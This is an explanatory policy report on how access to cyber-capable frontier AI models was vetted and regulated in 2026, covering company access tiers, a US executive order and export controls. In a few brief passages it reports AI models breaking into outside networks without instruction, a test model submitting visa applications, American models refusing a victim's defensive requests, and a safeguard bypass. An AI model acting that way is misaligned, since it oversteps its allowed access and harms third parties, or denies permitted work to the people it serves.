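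Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to a single unnamed source familiar with the programme who spoke to Axios in April. Applicants could still be treated quite differently before vetting begins. A small water utility starts with an application form, whereas Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* describes a demonstration in Washington for about 50 government cyber specialists, and briefings meant to get the other Five Eyes governments vetted and signed up.

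### The terms in late 2026

On October 6 Anthropic began accepting applications for access to Mythos. It had previously used its Cyber Verification Program to relax the safeguards on weaker models for security professionals. The programme now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos, and existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier. OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak Access and divides it into Blue and Red. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's published customer terms.

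| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit on an organisation's users |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 users |
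| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Individuals and organisations | Standard safeguards remain on the strongest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Businesses and other organisations | GPT-6 Cyber needs a separate approval |

Access has widened most at the lowest tier of Anthropic's scale. In April, about fifty organisations worldwide had the Mythos model series. Now an independent researcher with a paid subscription, a passport and a phone camera can apply to use it, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Anthropic reserves exploit development for the higher tiers, so these researchers do not get everything those organisations got.

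A penetration-testing firm can qualify for those tiers with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house team must prove that the company runs a serious security programme, for instance with a current certificate or a bug bounty scheme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for a year. Anthropic does not ask government teams for that proof, so its rules are slightly easier on governments than on companies. All applicants for these tiers must confirm that they have phishing-resistant logins, background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic.

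OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, to verify their identity and to sign in with secure methods that include a physical security key. Organisations follow a separate process. Neither company lets customers resell their access, but Anthropic allows approved firms to use Mythos in security work for clients and, in some cases, to build it into a defensive product, provided the client never gives the model instructions or sees its raw output. Many organisations that would never pass the vetting, or never apply, may benefit from the model this way. They would receive a patch or an alert but could not ask for an exploit.

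### A leak and a refusal

A small group from a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview on April 7, Glasswing's first day, according to a person familiar with the matter and documents seen by Bloomberg. Just Security reports that the group came in through one of Anthropic's vendors, so careful selection of Glasswing members could not have prevented the breach. The later rules on logins, devices and network traffic cover members' own security rather than that of vendors.

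The other early test was a request from China. The New York Times reported in May that a member of a Chinese think tank had asked Anthropic for access at a conference in Singapore in April, and that the company had refused. US officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed the request. The Chinese embassy in the United States said it was not familiar with the request and denied that the government was involved. No published evidence settles which account is correct.

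A company can easily refuse someone who asks openly, but a state that badly wanted the model could apply through a front company or put pressure on an approved user. The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, includes among its grounds for refusal the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone diverts the model's abilities elsewhere and the risk that a government compels access. It does not name any country. In the same list, Anthropic promises more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. That fits poorly with a Financial Times report, relayed in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations.

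### Should companies be the gatekeepers?

Speed is the best argument for leaving the choice to the developer. Several Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks when Anthropic announced it. No government had a procedure for deciding who should have such a model, and designing one would have taken up much of a head start likely to last only months. The developer also knows the model best, can watch how people use it and can tighten a safeguard the same day. Just Security calls the approach uniquely effective for cyber risks, because people can use the same ability to fix systems almost as readily as to attack them.

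Although AI companies know their models, governments are better informed about which water utility or payment system would do a country the most harm if it failed. Anthropic already relies on governments to some extent, asking critical infrastructure operators that apply for Red Team Access to show their listing in an official sector registry.

In April, critics could fairly say that Glasswing had no public criteria. OpenAI made a version of this complaint a week after the launch, without naming Anthropic. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria and increasingly automated checks. The criticism is much weaker now that Anthropic has published its requirements, which it did in October. OpenAI's own criteria have become less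 objective than it promised, because it now also makes a subjective judgment about an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published terms provide for outside review of a refusal, which is still a problem. An organisation that Anthropic turns down may reapply to Anthropic after seven days. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it, and its programme is not available in every region. Automated checks also go wrong. After OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, it withdrew access from the individual Blue accounts affected, apologised and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Losing access is a nuisance for a hobbyist but could be much worse for a security team in the middle of an incident.

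Commercial interest is harder to judge, because the profitable choice and the careful one have often coincided. Restricting the models keeps them from most attackers but also makes them scarce, at a time when both companies were considering a stock market listing, as Axios noted in June. By then, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Security firms had the most to gain, since a firm with Mythos may find flaws that a competitor without it misses. Anthropic decides which security firms may build products on Mythos, and it also sells its own code scanner. This doesn't prove that Anthropic has favoured anyone, but a public regulator with such a stake in the market would have to withdraw from the decision.

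Handing the decision to the US government would not remove the conflict of interest. If the Journal's sources were right about computing power, the administration opposed wider access in April partly to protect its own use of the model. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from companies and the public sector might eventually be best placed to do this work. In December the companies still ran both programmes. A foreign power grid operator that wants Anthropic's highest tier must therefore satisfy a private company and pass a review in which another country's government takes part but the operator's own government has no formal role.

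## How the United States government obtains and reviews the models

American agencies had no automatic right to Mythos either. In April 2026 some were using the model while others were still asking for it, and CISA, the civilian cyber agency, did not have it. On June 2 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets developers show such models to the government before their chosen partners receive them. Officials finished the detailed rules in August but kept them secret. In October Trump gave a task force 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI in general.

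### Which agencies had Mythos

Anthropic briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on Mythos Preview in April, but CISA could not use the model. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that the NSA was already using it and that CAISI was reportedly testing it. The Treasury was negotiating for access, and Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director, was negotiating on behalf of civilian agencies.

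An intelligence agency therefore had the model before CISA, the agency whose job is to help others defend themselves. Utilities and hospitals look to CISA to tell them which threats matter and what to fix first, and it could hardly give them first-hand advice about a tool it had never used. It had also lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its next budget by as much as $707 million. Nobody has shown that the cuts delayed CISA's access, but they limited what it could do with the model once it had it. In Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos*, Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director at the White House, argued that however often the White House meets company chiefs, it needs agency staff to turn the meetings into policy and to check the results with the people who run the equipment.

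CISA received full access to Mythos Preview around June 10, two months after the announcement and about when Anthropic released the model's successor. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency still had no clear guidance from the White House. Technology leaders at other agencies also did not know how they were supposed to obtain the model or use it on their networks, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026).

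### The dispute with Anthropic

Part of the explanation is a dispute over who sets the limits on military use of AI, which led to the supply chain label and the court case. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

The Defense Department officially regarded Anthropic as a danger to its supply chain while the NSA, one of its own agencies, was using the company's most powerful model. This makes the label look more like pressure in a contract dispute than a finding about security. The label also made officials elsewhere in the government cautious, and several people would not discuss Mythos with Axios in April because of the lawsuit.

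On June 5 Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). It also forbids suppliers from disabling a model without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. This rule protects agencies from losing a model because of a dispute with its supplier. A week later, an export control order from the government's own Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for all customers. In late June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that the NSA was among those affected.

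### What the agencies use it for

Little is public about this. In April the organisations with access were mostly searching their own networks for flaws an attacker could exploit, a defensive use, according to Axios. *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, Russia Herald's reprint of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, cites the New York Times as reporting that the NSA was using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in software when it lost access. This secondhand account deserves some caution, and even if accurate, it doesn't show whether the NSA meant to report the weaknesses or exploit them.

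The clearest public claim about offensive use is still the Financial Times report about Anthropic's engineers at the NSA. Senator Warner's claim about classified systems, if correct, would suggest defensive work as well, since the government has good reason to test the systems it must protect. The NSA probably does both, given its two missions, but outsiders cannot tell how it divides its effort between them.

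### How the order came about

In late April Cairncross's office met with technology and cybersecurity companies, and separately with their trade groups. One early idea would have required the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). That went further than anything Trump later signed. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first to beat China.

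Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. He signed a revised version in private on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR found only two notable differences between the versions. The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The revision also added the secretary of commerce to the officials the agencies must consult.

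Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, also found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

Shortening the window was important. If Chinese developers were about seven months behind in the spring, as IAPS estimated, 90 days of government access could have used up nearly half of the time American defenders had such a model to themselves. The change involving the Commerce Department looked like a formality in June but mattered more later, because the department was running the reviews by October.

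### The order step by step

The order's third section concerns new models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to set up the procedure in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

The agencies first had to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials, including the director of CISA. The threshold concerns only hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen would not qualify on that basis. The agencies may share their assessments with developers where appropriate, but the order has no provision for publishing them. Britain's AISI, by contrast, publishes its scores along with the limits of its tests.

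A company may then ask the government whether a model it is developing passes the threshold. If the model does, the company may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This period comes before the first limited release, and a public release may come much later or never. The government must protect the company's secrets, guard against insiders and accept limits on how it uses the model.

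This section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* does not require the government to tell software makers about flaws it finds during those 30 days. The NSA has a reason to keep some of those flaws secret, and it would be using the model before most of the organisations that could repair them. The order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of vulnerabilities, but it does not require review findings to go there.

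The company and the government then choose together which trusted partners receive early access. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order does not define a trusted partner, set criteria for choosing one or explain what happens if the two sides disagree. In April, the White House had objected to Anthropic's list when there was no procedure for choosing partners jointly. The order gives officials an accepted role in drawing up later lists, at least for companies that take part.

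A separate part of the order deals with the organisations that were waiting for access in April. Trump told CISA to make it easier for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks to obtain defensive tools. These tools may include covered frontier models "where appropriate". CISA had 30 days to issue directives for this and related purposes, but did not receive Mythos Preview itself until the second week of that period.

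### What the promise of no licence covers

The last clause of the third section provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing an AI model. A company therefore breaks no rule if it skips the review and publishes a new model without asking the NSA.

But the limit applies only to powers that the section itself might have created. The order's general provisions preserve the authority that other laws already give government departments. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its existing power to control exports against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the same provisions, the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a company that thought a review unfair could not sue based on the order alone.

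Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but pointed to the substantial machinery behind it, including the NSA's tests. The firm also described it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release, overlooking the Commerce Department's May agreements. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Once a company has built that time into its schedule, taking part adds little burden, and refusing looks like a deliberate choice.

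### The framework nobody may read

On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

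According to these accounts, a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Its definition is narrower than the order's, which made no exception for open-weight models. It is also vaguer, because the order tied the category to measured hacking ability. The framework will probably not apply to companies with less advanced models.

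During the review, few employees may use the model, and it must stay in a highly secure environment with detailed logs of who opens it. These precautions are sensible because a stolen copy would be very valuable to another state, and Mythos Preview had leaked to outsiders on its first day. Various officials take part in the review rather than a single office. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. Testing a nearly finished model avoids the problem AISI had with its early checkpoint in April, but leaves the company less time to fix what testers find.

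The largest developers had some influence on the text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft in July and sent joint comments asking to continue A/B testing, in which a company compares two versions of a model, without government interference. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that the White House agreed. Smaller companies had no comparable chance to comment, although they could reach the threshold later.

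### Open-weight models and foreign governments

The framework's largest gap is that it excludes open-weight models. It explicitly avoids restricting them after release, which is practical because nobody can recall them. But this makes review before release more important, since that is the only chance to act on a problem.

Chinese developers would presumably not have submitted their models to the NSA, so including open-weight models in the review would mainly have affected American developers. Some officials may have feared that this would handicap them against Chinese competitors. Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang argues for open models, had staff in the August meetings, and Huang had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. There is no public evidence that these contacts are the reason the review leaves out open-weight models. A review limited to closed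 American models covers a shrinking share of the danger now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos 5.

For other countries, the most important open question is whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* could not establish this. The European Union declined to comment and the British government did not answer. The order does not require a trusted partner to be American, but an ally planning its defences cannot know whether its agencies would get the next model at the same time as American companies, some months later or not at all.

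Allies have also had less public information from CAISI. In June, officials told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came during a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, still came out in July. Governments without their own access to the leading American models depended mainly on the developers and AISI for information about them.

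### When a request is hard to refuse

On June 26, two weeks after the export control order against Anthropic, and after discussions with the administration, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It said it was complying with a government request. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July, so the delay was short. No law required OpenAI to comply, and the government had not yet created its framework for such requests.

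OpenAI may have agreed with the officials about the risk, since it already restricted its most permissive models to vetted users. But it had also just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight, and had reason to fear the same treatment even if officials never threatened it. After June 12, no American developer could be confident that refusing a request would not lead to something worse, so such requests were not really voluntary.

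The government has other ways to put pressure on developers that refuse. Besides export controls, Campus Technology lists contracts, research funding and classified work. The Pentagon had already responded to a disagreement with Anthropic over contract terms by giving the company an official label that warned others away from it. A month's delay would do less harm than these penalties to a developer that sells to federal agencies.

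In July CNBC reported that the government would now have to explicitly approve the lists of partners for Glasswing and for OpenAI's programme. It cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that the White House would decide which companies got new models through Gold Eagle, the new vulnerability clearinghouse. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* sided with CNBC's sources and argued that the government had gained control over distribution without legislation.

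The companies' published terms from October suggest a less sweeping arrangement, since they mention government review only for Anthropic's highest tier. CNBC's sources may have described a plan that officials later narrowed, or an arrangement that applies only to the first release of a new model. The government's role would still matter in either case, because a head start is most useful when a model is first released.

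By October the Commerce Department had carried out voluntary reviews of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to people who spoke to Axios. Within about four months of the order, the reviews had become normal practice for the three companies with the strongest American models.

### Flexible judgment or fixed rules

The administration's main argument is that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. Scott Kupor, a former Silicon Valley investor who runs the federal government's personnel office, said in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) that the worst course would be to write regulation that assumes knowledge stands still. The hacking tests partly support him. Models went from never beating AISI's ranges to routinely solving them within months, so a law that named a particular score in April would have been out of date by the summer.

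Officials also have good reasons to keep the tests secret. Detailed tests of offensive hacking could help others evaluate and improve their attack tools, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to look weaker than it is.

Neither argument justifies secrecy about the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from knowing which official makes the decision, how long a company must wait for an answer or how it can appeal. On August 3, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) asked the administration what standards it uses, which laws it relies on, which agencies decide, whether independent experts can take part and how a company can contest a restriction. They also asked about any changes to a model that officials had requested while an export control or another penalty was in prospect. They gave the administration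 30 days to reply and asked it to work with Congress on a permanent law.

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns in June, but complained that customers and allies cannot plan around restrictions that come without notice and follow no published standard. A hospital that builds its defences on an American model has to consider whether the model will still be available next month. Their complaint is strong because Anthropic's customers had just lost access to two models for more than two weeks through no fault of their own.

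The senators' argument about China is weaker. They warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that a Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June 12 order. That rise reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show that customers switched. Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown University researcher, told Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. He agreed that the administration's unpredictability makes matters worse, but added that China could become unpredictable too, since its officials were reportedly discussing whether to keep their best models from foreigners.

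The letter's best example concerns Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July an OpenAI model broke into its network during an internal test, without instructions to do so. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the intrusion because American ones refused too many of its requests. The senators suggested that American developers were being overcautious because they feared an unpredictable government. They offered no evidence for this, and the refusals could equally have come from the developers' own safeguards. Still, Hugging Face found American models unsuitable for its defence after an American model attacked it, an outcome that programmes for vetted defenders are meant to prevent.

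The same intrusion exposed another limit of the June order. A review in the last month before release comes too late if a model breaks into outside systems before then. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the model had not been released. OpenAI took several days to realise that its own system was responsible. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, and one of those models was also for internal research only. Banks asked how a "FINRA for AI" might cover such cases (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). FINRA is the private body that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight.

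Others want less government involvement. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks wrote that slowing American companies down was "how you lose the AI race". He and the senators both fear losing customers to China, but he wants fewer restrictions, while they want restrictions that companies can foresee. Both can cite the summer of 2026, when the administration was officially committed to voluntary cooperation but occasionally issued sudden orders.

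As of September 10, the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September, Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that commits them to independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump himself called the accord "morally binding", an acknowledgment that nobody can enforce it in court.

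Kupor and other officials think it has legal force through securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors. In their view, outside audits and reports to a company's board have serious consequences under that law. This could make executives careful about what they tell the market, but it would protect a water utility only indirectly, because securities law compensates shareholders for a fall in the share price and doesn't compensate the utility's customers for a loss of water.

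On October 4 Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, which he called the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred name for the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other leaders are Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members.

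The group includes officials from both sides of the administration's disagreement over AI oversight. Bessent and Wiles had worked privately for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Michael, like Sacks, worried that new rules would slow development or protect the largest companies from competition. Curi reported that Clayton was expected to bring cohesion to the group, much as he does with the intelligence agencies. Kupor suggested that the group might eventually divide AI regulation among several agencies, but said it was too early to know.

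The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started the 120-day period. It asked the president's science advisers to report on AI risks in three areas, one of which is cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Clayton and Cairncross took charge of a working group on the September accord.

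Michael has the most concrete job, which is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The first case before the task force involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The system could fill part of the gap Banks identified, because companies would report incidents whether or not they had released the model. But participants discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so it was unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

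In early December the task force was less than halfway through its term, which runs until mid-February 2027. Until it makes recommendations and Trump acts on them, the US government's review of new models depends on the June order, the unpublished framework and the companies' willingness to take part.

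## The June 2026 export control order

On June 12 Trump's Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Trump's order of June 2 had not required developers to get a licence for an AI model. The requirement was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on them.

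### The letter and the shutdown

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12, three days after releasing the two models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company needed a licence before letting any foreign national use either model anywhere, including inside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a News Times reprint of a Bloomberg article. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

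Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Knowing users' locations would not have helped much, because the export rules treat a Canadian in Chicago on a temporary visa as foreign and a Canadian with US permanent residence as American. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, as Greenberg Traurig points out, so a developer may not know who is behind them. That evening Anthropic switched off both models for every customer and left its other models running.

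Sorting the users of Mythos 5 might have been easier, since only a few Glasswing partners had it. But each American partner would still have had to keep its foreign employees from using the model.

### What happened before the letter

Administration officials described the order as a last resort. One of them told Axios that they had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic refused to pull back the model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

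Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which unlocks a specific task without disabling the safeguards in general. After further tests, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. It also said that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

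The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic considered the bypass trivial and may well have refused to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people over it. The company has the better evidence on how serious the bypass was, even though it was judging its own product, because the government has published none. The officials' best reply is that Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, so even a minor bypass was a reason to fear a more serious one, and two hours was hardly enough time to find out whether one existed.

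### How the controls ended

Over 80 security specialists and company leaders, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic and the government continued to talk daily. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again, as first reported in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

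The administration approved these partners, and Lutnick listed them in an annex to his letter. Anthropic described the first group as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. So a French engineer at a listed American company could use the model, but the French government's cyber specialists could not. Fable 5 stayed blocked, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

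On June 30 the department ended the controls on both models. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day, but was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Bove (2026) described the end of the standoff as a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Before the controls ended, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for government tests.

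Part of the problem in June was that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a bypass is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would have scored low on added ability. A shared scale would at least have let the two sides argue about specific points.

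It isn't clear which of these changes persuaded Lutnick. His letter of June 26 cited "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but gave no details. The classifier dealt with the reported bypass, but the other commitments went well beyond it. The controls gave the department leverage over models that Anthropic had not yet released, whether or not that was their original purpose.

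### What the law counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian products that also have military uses. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover goods, software and "technology", which here means technical information. The simplest kind of export is sending or taking one of these items out of the United States. The rules also apply when someone moves an item from one foreign country to another, or passes it to a new user within a foreign country.

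An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If an American company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence, called a "deemed export". For example, if an Indian engineer in California opens a controlled design file, that is a deemed export to India. The rule exists because people can take what they learn back home.

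Companies usually learn from published lists and rules whether they need a licence. BIS can also use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has often followed them with public rules.

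The Anthropic letter was therefore an ordinary instrument, but it was much broader than earlier letters, which typically concerned particular customers. It covered every foreign national, for products that had needed no export licence the day before. The requirement would stay in force until BIS changed or withdrew it. Anthropic could apply for licences through the usual online portal, but applying for each foreign user was hardly practical for a product on general sale.

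### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

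Neither provision fits the order easily. The military intelligence rule concerns specific countries, but the order applied to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) concedes that the public record gives some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence use, given the models' reported attack capabilities, but finds no precedent for applying these grounds so broadly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

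The government could answer that a ban limited to users in China and Russia would be easy to evade. Someone working for Chinese intelligence can open an account in Denmark, and Anthropic could not tell users' nationalities apart. This is a reasonable argument for broad controls, but it doesn't show that the regulation authorises them.

The first provision is more flexible, and the word "interim" suits an emergency. The objection to using it is procedural. Four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had consulted other departments and given public notice. On their reading, the same section of the act requires both before the government controls an emerging technology.

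Anthropic might also have been exempt, because the regulations exclude software that is already widely available. This exclusion partly reflects the constitutional protection of free access to information. Harvard Law Review considers the argument plausible. It would be stronger for Fable 5, which anyone could buy, than for Mythos 5.

### Whether answering a prompt exports a model

Even if the department has the authority to control these models, it must still show that Anthropic exports them. When someone in Paris sends a prompt to Fable 5, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and the user receives only text, not the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model and are needed to run a copy. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that users abroad get access to a capability, while possession of the technology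 stays in the United States.

The department's past statements are the main obstacle to calling this an export. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in late June, according to Mayer Brown. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a "release", because it does not reveal the technology. A deemed export requires a release, so without one the department would have had no authority over foreign users inside the United States.

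Congress appears to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of American technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent his letter. The bill is some evidence that the department lacked this power, but legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists.

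In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, thought the order had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework. He thinks how well export law fits depends on exactly what the government is controlling.

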